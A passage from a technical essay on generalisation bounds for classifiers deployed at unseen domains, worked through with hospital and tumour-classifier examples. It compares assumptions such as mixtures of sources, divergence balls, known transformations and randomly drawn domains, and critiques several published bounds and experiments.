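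R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + Pr_T(h ≠ h′) − Pr_S(h ≠ h′).

This can give a tighter bound than the divergence does, because h is fixed and the search covers only its partner. It also replaces λ with a condition that is easier to think about: the true labels are no worse for h than the worst classifier the search could find. That condition is still an assumption about target labels. On the hospital with reversed labels, both methods would give roughly the error measured at the first source, which was 0.05 for the earlier classifier. Its true error at the hospital with reversed labels is 0.95.

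A better estimator would still need some such assumption. Suppose a method gave the correct accuracy for every classifier. The developer could change a classifier's answers on one group of inputs and see whether the estimated accuracy rose or fell, which would show whether most of that group had label 0 or 1. The method would therefore reveal the labels, but by the two-worlds argument, unlabelled data cannot reveal them.

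### What labelled target examples add

If the fourth hospital also diagnoses a random sample of its patients, the developer can apply Hoeffding's inequality to the target. For a classifier fixed in advance and tested on m labelled target examples, the probability that the true error exceeds the measured error by ε or more is at most exp(−2mε²). With ε = 0.1, 150 examples are enough to say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is less than 10 percentage points above the measured one. At the same confidence, a margin of 10 points in both directions takes 185 examples, and an upper margin of 5 points takes 600.

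This calculation requires independent examples that represent the patients on whom the hospital will use the classifier, so a hundred and fifty patches from two or three slides would not qualify. It needs no divergence, no λ and no assumption linking the hospitals.

A serious failure can be detected with even fewer samples. The tumour classifier's error was 3.4% at the sources and 32.7% at the worse of the two unseen hospitals. In 20 independent patches from that hospital, it would make four or more mistakes about 93% of the time. If its error there were still 3.4%, this would happen about 0.4% of the time.

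Training on the labelled examples requires more of them, because the guarantee then has to cover every rule in H. For linear rules on ten measurements, the VC bound that Redko and colleagues state requires about 46,000 examples for a margin of 0.1. That bound is pessimistic, but the comparison is a good reason to keep some labelled target examples out of training.

A developer who trains on target examples must also decide how much weight to give the source data. In Ben-David and colleagues' analysis, as Redko and colleagues present it, this depends on a quantity A, which is half the estimated divergence plus λ plus an allowance for sampling error. Once there are more than roughly V/A² labelled target examples, the bound is lowest when the learner ignores the source data altogether. With V = 11, that threshold is about 120 examples if A is 0.3 and 1,100 if A is 0.1. These figures are only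 a rough guide, because they come from minimising an upper bound on the error rather than the error itself, and because A includes λ.

### A batch or a description at prediction time

In a case between domain generalisation and domain adaptation, the developer trains on source data alone, but the deployed classifier receives some information about the new domain along with each input, such as a batch of unlabelled images or a description of the hospital. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) analyses how much this information can help. It points out that the original formulation of domain generalisation, from 2011, already gave the predictor the distribution of the new domain's inputs, and that most later work dropped it.

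In their model, domains are random draws from a meta-distribution, a probability distribution over domains. Each comes with metadata M, which carries partial information about the domain D. They compare the lowest average risk achievable by a predictor that sees only the input, by one that also sees the metadata, and by one that knows the domain completely:

R_pool ≥ R_info ≥ R_full.

The order follows from the fact that a predictor can always ignore extra information. How large the gaps are depends on how often the best predictors disagree and how much each disagreement costs. Let γ(x, d) be the probability of the most likely label for input x in domain d, minus the probability of the second most likely. Then

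E[γ(X, D) · 1(f_full ≠ f_info)] ≤ R_info − R_full ≤ Pr(f_full ≠ f_info),

where f_full and f_info are the best predictors with full and partial information, and the indicator 1(…) is 1 when they disagree and 0 otherwise. The same kind of bound holds for the gap between R_pool and R_info.

Two people, equally likely to be asked, judge whether a remark is positive. One says yes with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2. A predictor that isn't told who is judging should answer "positive" and will be wrong 45% of the time, while one that is told will be wrong 15% of the time. Their answers differ only for the second person, who is asked half the time and for whom γ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The lower bound on the gap in error rates is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which equals the actual gap, and the upper bound is 0.5. With two labels the lower bound is always exact, because the wrong label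 must be the second most likely one.

Zhu and colleagues describe R_full as the goal of domain adaptation and the gap between R_info and R_full as the difference between generalisation and adaptation. This is true of an adapter who knows the target's labels, but one with unlimited unlabelled inputs knows only the target's input distribution, which is one choice of M in this model. Such an adapter can reach R_info but not, in general, R_full. For example, if worlds A and B are equally likely, R_info is ½ and R_full is 0, however many copies of x* the adapter has seen.

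The theory also predicts when metadata should help. Suppose that γ, now calculated from the input and the metadata, is always at least g, and that the best predictors for two independently drawn values of the metadata disagree with probability at least e. Then metadata lower the best achievable risk by at least g·e/2. If one classifier is optimal in every domain, metadata cannot lower this risk. They may still help a limited class of predictors, but the benefit should disappear as the class grows.

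### What the experiments show about unseen domains

Zhu and colleagues tested these predictions on three datasets, comparing pooled ERM with ERM that also receives metadata.

| Task | Metadata | Pooled ERM | ERM with metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment as judged by individual annotators | Demographic profile | 49.1% | 90.5% |
| Star ratings of Amazon reviews | 20 other reviews by the same person, without ratings | 72.2% | 73.4% |
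| Objects in four image styles (PACS), smallest to largest gain among the six models in the main results | Short description of the style | 98.6% (CLIP, large) to 91.7% (DINOv3, small) | 98.6% to 93.3% |

The result for annotators is very strong, but it probably does not concern unseen domains. Each annotator counts as a domain, described by a profile that lists age, income, politics, region and other details. The training data come from 1,481 annotators and the test data from 878, and Zhu and colleagues do not say whether the two groups overlap. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same dataset and reports a total of 1,481 annotators. If that total is right, every annotator in the test set also supplied training labels. A profile this detailed may identify one person or a very small group, and a model can then learn that person's or group's habits from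 the training labels.

Deng and colleagues gave the language model BERT learned vectors that represent each annotator and that annotator's past labels. When the same annotators appeared in training and testing, accuracy rose from 47.1% to 64.6%. When the test annotators were new, it fell from 43.9% to between 37.0% and 40.8%, depending on the vectors used. A demographic profile could transfer better, since it describes a new person as well as a familiar one, but only a test on held-out annotators would show how much of the rise to 90.5% would remain.

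The Amazon experiment tested on 1,334 unseen reviewers after training on 1,252 others. The gain was 1.2 percentage points, while the pooled model's accuracy varied by about 1.1 points between runs. Accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. In further tests with fixed text features, using metadata also raised average accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points, so the effect is probably real but small. This fits a 2022 comparison across ten datasets, cited by Zhu and colleagues, in which methods that used unlabelled data often failed to improve on strong ERM baselines.

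PACS consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and each test holds out one style. A dog has the same label in all four styles, so a single classifier should be optimal and the gains should shrink as models grow. They mostly do, falling from 1.4 points for the small DINOv2 image network to 0.3 for the large one. But in the fuller results, a mid-sized DINOv3 model gained 2.7 points, more than the small DINOv3 model, so size alone does not explain the pattern.

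The table below sets out what each kind of target information lets a developer estimate, and what remains to be assumed.

| Setting | Data held | Terms estimable | Terms assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | Labelled source examples | Source risks, divergences between sources | Distance to the target, joint error |
| Description at prediction time | The same, plus descriptions of the sources and the target | Source risks, how labels vary with the description among the sources | That labels vary with the description in the same way at the target |
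| Unlabelled batch at prediction time | Labelled source examples, then target inputs after training | Source risks, and the distance to the target once the batch arrives | Joint error, or a stable link between a domain's inputs and its labels |
| Domain adaptation without target labels | Labelled source examples and target inputs during training | Source risks, distance to the target | Joint error, or covariate shift with enough overlap |
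| Labelled target sample | A random sample of target inputs with labels | Target risk itself | That the sample represents future use; nothing about the sources |

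## Assuming that the target lies near the sources

A developer who has no data from the fourth hospital can bound the classifier's risk there only by assuming something about the hospital. One approach is to assume that it belongs to a specified set of possible targets, then find the classifier's highest risk on any member of that set. If the assumption is true, the risk at the fourth hospital cannot be higher. The bound holds for every hospital in the set, not just for an average one, and people who know the fourth hospital can help judge whether it belongs there without knowing any learning theory.

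### Mixtures of the sources

The simplest set is the convex hull of the sources, which contains all their weighted mixtures. Suppose the fourth hospital is a new clinic that takes over a random selection of patients from each of the other three and uses their laboratories. If a share wᵢ of its patients come from source i, its joint distribution over inputs and labels is the mixture Σ wᵢ Pᵢ, and

R_T(h) = Σ wᵢ Rᵢ(h) ≤ max Rᵢ(h).

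The equality holds because the average loss over a population is the weighted average of the losses over its parts. A weighted average never exceeds the largest value being averaged, so the developer can bound the clinic's loss without knowing the weights. If a classifier has error rates of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08 at the three sources, its error rate at the clinic is at most 0.08. This bound does not involve a divergence, the joint error λ or a hypothesis class, and it holds however much the three sources differ.

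The assumption restricts the target's labels as well as its inputs. If all the sources give an input the same label, every mixture of them does too, so the hull excludes a target with reversed labels. It also excludes any target that produces the input x*, which no source produces.

*Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* gives a corollary of its bound for the case where all domains share one labelling function and the target's inputs are a mixture of the sources' inputs. Together, these assumptions make the target's joint distribution a mixture of the sources' joint distributions. The corollary still adds ε, the largest divergence between any two sources, to the weighted source risk.

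This term is left over from the proof of the general theorem. The proof starts with γ, the divergence between the target and the closest mixture, and replaces it with the average divergence between the target and the individual sources. It then shows that the divergence between the target and each source is at most γ + ε. The corollary sets γ and the labelling mismatch to zero only at the end, so ε remains. Setting the target equal to the mixture before the replacement would have removed both γ and ε.

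In the blood-marker example with two sources, the rule that flags no one has risks of 0.2 and 0.3. Its risk on an equal mixture of the two is exactly 0.25, but the corollary gives 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45. *MADG* (Dayal, Cenkeramaddi and colleagues, 2023) keeps the same kind of term in a margin-based version of the bound. *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) adds 2ε for targets inside the hull, which gives 0.65. These bounds are correct but loose, and they wrongly suggest that a target inside the hull is safe only if the sources resemble each other.

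### Allowing some distance from the hull

Few new hospitals will be exact mixtures of old ones. The total variation distance between two domains is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any single event, where an event may here involve both input and label. Suppose the target is within total variation ρ of some mixture Q. "The classifier makes a mistake" is one such event, so its probability differs by at most ρ between Q and the target. Therefore

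R_T(h) ≤ R_Q(h) + ρ ≤ max Rᵢ(h) + ρ.

The same holds for any loss between 0 and 1. For the classifier with source errors of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08, the bound grows with ρ as follows.

| ρ | Bound on the target's error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 0.92 | 1 (vacuous) |

No better bound is possible for this set. If we reverse the labels of a share ρ of the third source's patients, choosing only patients the classifier gets right, we get a domain within distance ρ of that source whose error rate is exactly 0.08 + ρ.

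A stricter assumption is easier to explain to a hospital. Suppose a share 1 − ρ of the target's patients are a random sample from some mixture of the sources, and nothing is known about the rest. The target's error rate is then at most (1 − ρ) × 0.08 + ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.172 instead of 0.18.

The tumour classifier from *WILDS* shows how large ρ can be. Its error rate was 3.4% on held-back patches from its three training hospitals. If each hospital supplied a third of those patches, the error rate at any one of them was at most 10.2%. Its error rates at the two unseen hospitals were 21.3% and 32.7%. If these are close to the true risks, the two hospitals were at distances of at least 0.11 and 0.22 from the hull, and a developer who had assumed ρ = 0.05 would have given both a guarantee that did not hold.

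Sicilia and colleagues' reference set also includes domains outside the hull. In their example, one source is uniform between 0 and 2, and another is uniform between 2 and 4. A domain that is uniform between 1 and 3 belongs to the reference set, although it is not a mixture of the sources.

But the hull's guarantee does not extend to every domain in this set. Suppose the correct rule flags readings up to 3 and a classifier flags only those up to 1. The classifier is wrong about readings between 1 and 3, which make up half of each source but all of the third domain, so its error rate doubles from 0.5 to 1. The nearest mixture is at a total variation distance of 0.5, so the bound above gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is the actual error rate. Sicilia and colleagues' bound gives 1.5, because it adds half the divergence between the two sources. Assuming that the target belongs to their set helps to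 reduce a distance in the bound, but the bound still includes the divergence between sources and the joint error.

### Training for the worst mixture

The hull bound applies to any classifier, including one trained by ERM. Because the bound depends on the largest source risk, a developer can also train the classifier to make that risk small, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation. Its stated aim is to minimise the highest risk over all mixtures of the sources, but Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) note in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* that this is equivalent to minimising the highest risk over the sources.

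*Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) proposed the same aim for models trained on data from many phones or other devices, where the mix of users after deployment may differ from the mix in training. One of its examples shows both the benefit and the drawback. Every case has the same input, but the label is always 1 in one domain and 1 half the time in the other. A predictor assigns a probability to label 1 and is scored by the logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label.

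| Predictor | Probability given to label 1 | Loss where the label is always 1 | Loss where it is 1 half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on equal amounts of pooled data | 75% | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Trained for the worst mixture | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Robust training lowers the worst loss by 0.14, a reduction that no amount of pooled data would achieve. But it more than doubles the loss on the easier domain, so if the target resembles that domain, the robust predictor is the worse choice.

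Mohri and colleagues let the developer restrict the weights. If no source can make up more than half of the target, the highest possible error for the earlier classifier is half of 0.08 plus half of 0.06, or 0.07. The source data do not supply such limits.

The number of examples from each source also matters. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that Mohri and colleagues' guarantee depends on the smallest sample held by any device, so it is loose when devices have only a few hundred examples each. Small samples also make test results less precise. For three sources and 95% confidence overall, Hoeffding's inequality requires an allowance for sampling error of 0.014 for a source with 10,000 independent test examples, but 0.14 for a source with 100.

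Another proposal, which Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse, extends the hull by letting each weight fall as low as −α, though the weights must still add up to 1. With α = 0.5 and the same three error rates, the worst choice puts a weight of 2 on the third source and −0.5 on each of the others, which gives 0.16 − 0.055 = 0.105. This exceeds 0.08 only because the sources' error rates differ. If all three were 0.08, the result would be 0.08 for every α, however far away the target was. The weighted combination may also contain negative probabilities, in which case no hospital could match it.

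Rosenfeld and colleagues call the emphasis on the worst case "often unnecessarily conservative", though they accept that it can suit safety-critical applications. They also cite an earlier finding that, with modern neural networks, group robust optimisation did no better than strongly regularised ERM. That finding concerns which classifier to train, and the hull bound holds for a classifier trained by either method.

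### Balls around a source distribution

Much work on robust optimisation starts from a single distribution, such as the pooled sources S, and considers every target within some distance of it. The choice of distance determines which shifts this set includes.

An f-divergence compares two domains through the ratio of the probabilities they give to each example. One member of this family is the χ² divergence,

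χ²(T, S) = Σ (T(z) − S(z))² / S(z),

where z runs over pairs of input and label. With 0-1 loss, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √( χ²(T, S) · R_S(h) · (1 − R_S(h)) ).

In the original blood-marker example, the share of low readings falls from 50% in the source to 20% in the target, and the share of high readings rises from 20% to 50%, so the χ² divergence is 0.09/0.5 + 0.09/0.2 = 0.63. The rule that flags no one has a source risk of 0.2, so the bound is 0.2 + √(0.63 × 0.16), or about 0.52, compared with a true target risk of 0.5.

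A ball of this kind suits a target where familiar patients appear in unfamiliar proportions. If a group makes up 10% of the source, a target consisting only of that group has a χ² divergence of 9, so a ball of radius 9 covers every group at least that large, even if nobody has recorded who belongs to it. But no ball of finite radius contains a target with new inputs, because the divergence is infinite if T gives any probability to an example, such as x*, that has none under S. The same is true of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of T from S, another common choice. Total variation is also an f-divergence, but it never exceeds 1, so it does not have this limitation.

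The Wasserstein distance can stay small even when the target contains new inputs, because it measures how far probability must move. It therefore needs a distance between individual examples. If moving an example by one unit changes the loss by at most L, then moving the distribution by W changes the risk by at most L × W. Suppose a new scanner brightens every image by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If L is 2, the risk rises by at most 0.1, even though the two scanners may never produce the same image and the total variation distance may be 1. The 0-1 loss has no finite L because it jumps at the classifier's decision boundary, so the developer has to use a smoother loss.

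The developer also has to decide how much distance a change of label adds. In the earlier example, where healthy source patients had odd readings and target patients had even ones, the readings only have to move by one unit. If labels cannot change as the readings move, a small ball contains the world where the target patients are healthy and excludes the world where they are ill. Choosing that ball relies on the doctor's belief that similar patients have similar health, which the source data cannot confirm for the even readings.

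The bound in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* contains a Wasserstein distance to the unseen target, so it gives no guarantee unless that distance is limited. The paper gives a "tractable" replacement for a related distance, between one held-out source and the others. The replacement is the sum of a training loss, a measure of how scattered the features are, and the diameter of the feature space. The first two terms are never negative, so the replacement is always at least as large as the diameter, however well the training goes. The diameter is already an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance, and it was known before training began.

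### Targets produced by known transformations

Sometimes the developer knows how a new domain will differ, for instance that cameras may be mounted at different angles. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) describes the possible targets by a family of transformations. Each transformation changes the inputs of the source distribution in a specified way but not the labels. The learner applies every transformation to the training data and picks the rule with the lowest worst-case error across the transformed copies.

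Let V be the VC dimension of the class formed by applying a transformation and then a rule from H. Montasser and colleagues prove that a sample size of order (V + ln(1/δ))/ε² is enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the chosen rule's worst error over the whole family is within ε of the lowest that any rule in H can reach. V can be much larger than the VC dimension of H. But for linear transformations, such as rotating an image or masking part of it, V is no larger than the VC dimension of H if the rules in H begin with an arbitrary linear map, as those of an ordinary feed-forward network do, even when there are infinitely many transformations.

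A developer with 10,000 independent held-back examples can also test 1,000 transformations by applying all of them to each example. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, none of the 1,000 true error rates exceeds its measured value by more than 0.022, compared with 0.012 for a single transformation. This guarantee uses no target data, and the targets it covers may lie entirely outside the convex hull. By the mixture argument, it also covers a hospital that uses several of the transformed scanners.

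If some rule in H makes no mistakes under any of the transformations, the developer can add the transformed examples to the training set and run ERM, a common practice called data augmentation. If no such rule exists, data augmentation minimises the average error over the transformations and may leave a high error on one of them. For a finite family, Montasser and colleagues give an algorithm that runs ERM repeatedly and puts more weight on the transformations where the error is high.

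A larger family of transformations is not always safer. In one example from Montasser and colleagues, every rule in H has an error of 49% under one of three transformations. One rule has an error of 1% under the other two, while another has 49% under those as well. Both rules have a worst error of 49%, so minimising the worst error may return the useless one. Montasser and colleagues suggest instead choosing the rule that achieves a low error on as many transformations as possible. The guarantee then covers only the transformations on which that rule has a low error.

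The family cannot include every transformation either. Under mild conditions, for any two distributions of numerical inputs, some transformation turns one into the other. The full family would therefore include one that makes healthy tissue look exactly like a tumour while keeping the label "healthy". No classifier can label both the original tumours and the transformed healthy tissue correctly.

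The table sets out what each set of targets requires.

| Set of targets | What source data supply | What the developer must choose | Shifts it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of the sources | Largest source risk | Any limits on the weights | New inputs, and new labels for inputs on which the sources agree |
| Within total variation ρ of a mixture | Largest source risk | ρ | Any shift with a distance above ρ |
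| Sicilia and colleagues' reference set | Source risks, largest divergence between sources | A limit on the joint error | Targets further from the sources, on average, than the two most distant sources are from each other |
| χ² or Kullback–Leibler ball | Highest risk over reweightings of the source data | Radius | Any input or label that the sources never produce |
| Wasserstein ball | Source risk under a smooth loss | Radius, distance between examples, cost of changing a label | Large average changes, and changes of label if these cost too much |
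| Known transformations | Error on each transformed copy | The family | Every other change, including posterior drift |

### Experiments on targets beyond the training data

Zhang and colleagues tested whether more source data reduce the error on unseen domains. In one experiment, they trained small networks to tell birds from cats in images that were either upright or rotated by 60°, then tested them on other rotations between 30° and 150°. As the training set grew, the error fell for small rotations but stayed high for large ones, and sometimes rose. The pattern was similar when they trained on sharp and slightly blurred images, where the error fell steadily for mild blur but not for extreme blur. Pre-training on other images lowered the error considerably, but at 135° it still rose as the training set grew.

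They also compared ten domain generalisation algorithms on handwritten digits rotated to six angles from 0° to 75°, leaving out one angle at a time. Most did well when the missing angle was between 15° and 60°. All did poorly when it was 0° or 75°, the ends of the range.

Zhang and colleagues interpret these results as a difference between targets inside and outside the convex hull, but this does not fit the definition of the hull. A mixture of upright images and images rotated by 60° contains only those two kinds, so a domain of images rotated by 30° is not a mixture of them. In total variation, it may be as far from the sources as a domain of images rotated by 150°. The successful targets all had angles between or near the training angles. Rosenfeld and colleagues mention this distinction in a footnote, where they suggest that, given a model of how the data arise, one could interpolate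 its parameters instead of mixing distributions.

The experiments are therefore better evidence for describing targets by transformations than for describing them by the hull. They show that a small change in a parameter such as angle or blur often harms performance only a little, while a large change often harms it a lot, whatever the total variation distance. A developer who knows that the target will be a rotated version of the source can rotate the source images to every angle and test the model on all of them.

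When no such parameter exists, it is hard to tell which sources lie near a target. Albuquerque and colleagues removed one source at a time from a benchmark of four photograph collections. With Caltech-101 as the target, a model trained with ERM on the other three collections reached 97.9% accuracy. Removing Pascal VOC lowered this to 84.7%, but removing either of the other two raised it slightly, to 98.6% or 98.8%. The researchers could measure these differences only because they had labelled images from the target.

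### Where the radius comes from

The main objection to all these sets is that we cannot tell from source data whether the target lies in them, because the same data are compatible with a target at any distance from the sources. Using the distances between the sources to estimate how far away the target is requires a further assumption about how the target arose, namely that it differs from the sources about as much as they differ from each other.

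For images, the distance may also be too large to be useful. If sketches are the target in PACS and the other three image styles never produce one, the total variation distance from the hull is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Albuquerque and colleagues nevertheless found that ERM classified 61.4% of the sketches correctly, with seven classes. Its accuracy was 90.0% when photographs were the unseen style, although the bound is the same for both targets.

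One response is to measure the distance on a coarser description of each image, such as the features a network extracts from it. The total variation argument uses only the event that the classifier errs, so it still holds for any description that, together with the label, determines whether the classifier errs. A coarser description never increases the distance. But the coarsest such description records only whether the classifier erred. The distance is then the difference in error rates, so assuming that it is small means assuming that the classifier works at the fourth hospital.

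The best reply to the objection is that evidence from outside the training data can justify a radius or a transformation. If referral records show that at least 95% of the new clinic's patients will be a random sample from the three existing hospitals, and their tissue goes through the same laboratories, the earlier classifier's error rate is at most 0.95 × 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.126, even if it misclassifies every other patient. A scanner's specifications may limit how much brighter its images can be, and the pathologist's knowledge of staining can justify a family of colour changes.

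This kind of knowledge supports a guarantee only for the differences it covers. A guarantee based on the family of colour changes does not cover a hospital that also cuts its tissue more thickly or sees a different form of the disease. Once the clinic opens, unlabelled images may show a colour outside the assumed range, and the developer should then withdraw the guarantee. Even if every colour is within the range, the diagnoses could still differ.

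## Assuming that domains are drawn at random

A developer who cannot say how much the fourth hospital differs from the other three may instead assume that all four are independent random draws from one large population of hospitals. A sample of hospitals then gives an estimate of the average error over that population, just as a sample of patients does in ordinary testing. The developer can make guarantees only about the average hospital or most hospitals, not about every hospital in a set.

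### A distribution over domains

As in Zhu and colleagues' model, the population is a meta-distribution μ over domains. Each draw from μ is one hospital's distribution P, and the patients at that hospital are then draws from P. The quantity to estimate is the average risk on a new domain:

R_μ(h) = E[R_P(h)], where P is a random draw from μ.

*Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) traces this two-stage model to Baxter's work of 1997 and 2000. Blanchard, Lee and Scott applied the model to domain generalisation in 2011, and Muandet and colleagues adopted it in 2013. The 2017 paper extends the 2011 paper and appeared in a journal in 2021.

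Random sampling links the sources to the target, a link that was missing from the two-worlds argument. As with patients in ordinary testing, a kind of hospital rare enough to be absent from many sources is also unlikely to be the target. If a kind makes up 10% of hospitals, the chance that it is absent from the sources is 73% with three sources but less than 5% with 29. This holds for any difference between hospitals, including posterior drift, because each draw from μ includes the labels.

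If hospitals are drawn at random, Hoeffding's inequality applies to them as it does to patients. Suppose a developer tests a finished classifier at n further hospitals drawn this way, with enough patients at each to measure the error there precisely. With 95% confidence, the average error across all hospitals in the population exceeds the measured average by less than √(ln(20)/(2n)). For a margin of 0.1, the developer needs 150 hospitals, the same as the number of labelled patients needed to estimate the error at one hospital. The tumour classifier from *WILDS* had error rates of 21.3% and 32.7% at two unseen hospitals. Their average is 27%, but with n = 2 the margin is 0.87, so the upper limit is above 1. Testing more patches from the same two hospitals would not reduce the margin.

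### Giving the predictor the domain's inputs

Flow cytometry motivated the original formulation, in which the predictor also receives unlabelled inputs from the new domain. An instrument measures properties of individual cells in a blood sample, and a pathologist separates one type of cell, such as lymphocytes, from the rest by drawing boundaries on scatter plots. Each patient is a domain and each cell is an example. The measurements vary between patients, but laboratories keep data from past patients whose cells an expert has already sorted, and every new patient's sample contains plenty of unlabelled cells.

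The method of Blanchard and colleagues, marginal transfer learning, relies on kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two objects are.

1. Represent each domain by its kernel mean embedding, the average of k′(x, ·) over its inputs x, where k′ is a kernel on inputs. With a Gaussian kernel, different input distributions have different embeddings.
2. Compute the squared distance between two embeddings. It equals the average similarity of two inputs from the first domain, plus the same average for the second domain, minus twice the average similarity of an input from one and an input from the other.
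3. Convert this distance into a similarity between domains, k_P, which is near 1 for close domains and near 0 for distant ones.
4. Multiply it by the similarity between individual inputs, k_X, and train an ordinary kernel classifier with the product.

With labels coded as +1 and −1, the prediction for an input x in a new domain T is the sign of

Σ αᵢⱼ yᵢⱼ k_P(Pᵢ, T) k_X(xᵢⱼ, x),

where the sum runs over all source examples and training sets the weights αᵢⱼ. Each source patient in effect votes, and the vote counts for more if both the patient and the patient's hospital resemble the new case.

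Suppose healthy patients at hospital A have blood-marker readings near 10 and ill patients have readings near 20, while the machine at hospital B adds 10 to every reading. A reading of 20 then means illness at A and health at B, so no classifier that sees only the reading can be right at both. At a new hospital, the readings cluster around 20 and 30, as they do at B. If the new hospital's similarity k_P is 0.9 to B and 0.3 to A, and the relevant patients have equal weights, a reading of 20 gets 0.9 votes for "healthy" and 0.3 for "ill". Setting k_P to 1 for every pair of domains would turn the method back into pooled training, and the votes would tie.

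Blanchard and colleagues prove that if a domain's input distribution determines how its labels depend on the inputs, the best predictor of this form is also the best possible predictor in almost every domain. They note that flow cytometry implicitly relies on this condition, since the expert labels cells from the scatter plots alone. A population that contains two hospitals with identical inputs and opposite labels violates the condition, and the best achievable risk is then what Zhu and colleagues call R_info.

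They also bound the gap between training loss and average risk for all predictors up to a given size. For n domains with m examples each, and a Gaussian-like kernel on the embeddings, the gap is of order

√((ln n + ln(1/δ))/m) + 1/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/n).

The part with m arises because the learner knows each input distribution only through a sample. The parts with n remain no matter how large m is. Blanchard and colleagues leave the constants unspecified, so the result gives a rate but no figure for a particular hospital network. They also prove that, as n and m grow together, the method's risk converges to the lowest risk that any predictor of this form can reach.

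The theorem allows that convergence to be arbitrarily slow. In *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression*, Holzleitner, Pereverzyev and Zellinger (2023) obtained a rate by also assuming that the best predictor for a domain is a linear function of the domain's embedding, plus random noise. The excess risk of their method then falls at a rate between 1/√n and 1/n, where n is the number of training domains. If n is fixed, more examples per domain do not bring their bound to zero.

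Muandet and colleagues instead used embeddings to look for a transformation of the inputs that makes the domains' input distributions similar while keeping the information about the label. Blanchard and colleagues regard this approach as a complement to their own.

### A bound for predictors that see only the input

*Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) proves a bound that covers classifiers given only an image and no description of its domain, as most image classifiers are. The bound uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of classifiers can fit noise. If each of k examples is given a random sign, +1 or −1, the complexity 𝓡ₖ is the expected value of the highest average of sign times loss that any classifier in the class reaches. It is 0 for a class with a single classifier and, under 0-1 loss, ½ for a class that can get any chosen subset of the k examples wrong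 and the rest right.

For losses between 0 and 1 that change no faster than the prediction does, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every f in the class satisfies

R_μ(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2𝓡ₘₙ + 2𝓡ₙ + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2mn)) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The table gives each term for three hospitals with 10,000 patients each, δ = 0.05 and linear rules on ten measurements, which have VC dimension 11.

| Term | What it covers | Size |
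|---|---|---|
| R̂(f) | Average loss on the source data | Measured |
| 2𝓡ₘₙ | Overfitting to the pooled examples | At most about 0.16 |
| 2𝓡ₙ | Overfitting to the choice of domains, as if each supplied one example | 1 |
| 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2mn)) | Chance variation among examples | 0.02 |
| 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) | Chance variation among domains | 2.35 |

The third row is 1 because these rules can label any 11 points in general position in every possible way, and there are only three domains. The last row alone is more than 2, and a bound is vacuous once it reaches 1. That row falls below 1 at 17 source domains, to 0.41 at 100, and to 0.1 only at about 1,660. Even then, the guarantee holds with only 90% confidence, because the failure probability is 2δ.

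Much of that requirement comes from the proof. Testing a finished classifier to within a margin of 0.1 takes only 150 fresh domains. But tighter constants could not make three domains enough in general. If a classifier is always right at half of all hospitals and always wrong at the rest, a developer who tests it at three random hospitals will see no errors one time in eight.

Li and colleagues conclude from the form of the bound that ERM's average risk exceeds the lowest in the class by an amount that typically falls as 1/√(mn) + 1/√n. To improve on ERM, a rival method would therefore need either a faster rate or an assumption about how domains arise. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2022), a revised version of the paper, adds lower bounds on the excess risk that no method can avoid in the worst case.

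They also conclude that a model meant for new domains should be simpler than one meant for new examples from the training domains, because the extra complexity term 𝓡ₙ penalises rich classes. They tested this with linear classifiers on six image datasets, training on three domains and varying the strength of regularisation, which penalises large weights. On every dataset, the best regularisation for an unseen domain was stronger than the best for new images from the training domains. This agrees with the theory, but other accounts of overfitting to the training domains would predict the same direction. The bound also cannot explain the size of the effect, because with three training domains it exceeds 1 at every setting.

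### From the average domain to most domains

An average error of 0.1 may mean an error of 0.1 at every hospital, or no errors at 90% of hospitals and nothing but errors at the rest. To say something about most hospitals, Li and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality. With probability at least 1 − κ over the draw of a new domain P,

R_P(f) ≤ R_μ(f) + √( ((1 − κ)/κ) · V ),

where V is the variance of the classifier's risk across domains. If the average error is 0.1 and the standard deviation between hospitals is 0.03, at least 80% of hospitals have an error of at most 0.16, at least 95% have at most 0.23, and at least 99% have at most 0.40.

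The developer doesn't know V, and three hospitals are too few to estimate it well. Li and colleagues therefore replace it with an upper limit based on the average, since a risk between 0 and 1 with an average of at most A has a variance of at most A. With A = 0.1, Cantelli's inequality then gives an error limit of 0.73 for at least 80% of hospitals, but its limit for 95% is above 1 and therefore vacuous. Markov's inequality is simpler and gives a tighter limit for 80%. The share of hospitals with an error of t or more is at most A/t, so at least 80% have an error below 0.5. Whenever Markov's limit is below 1, it is at least as tight as Cantelli's with this substitute for V. Cantelli's inequality is therefore useful only if there is separate evidence that the classifier performs consistently across hospitals.

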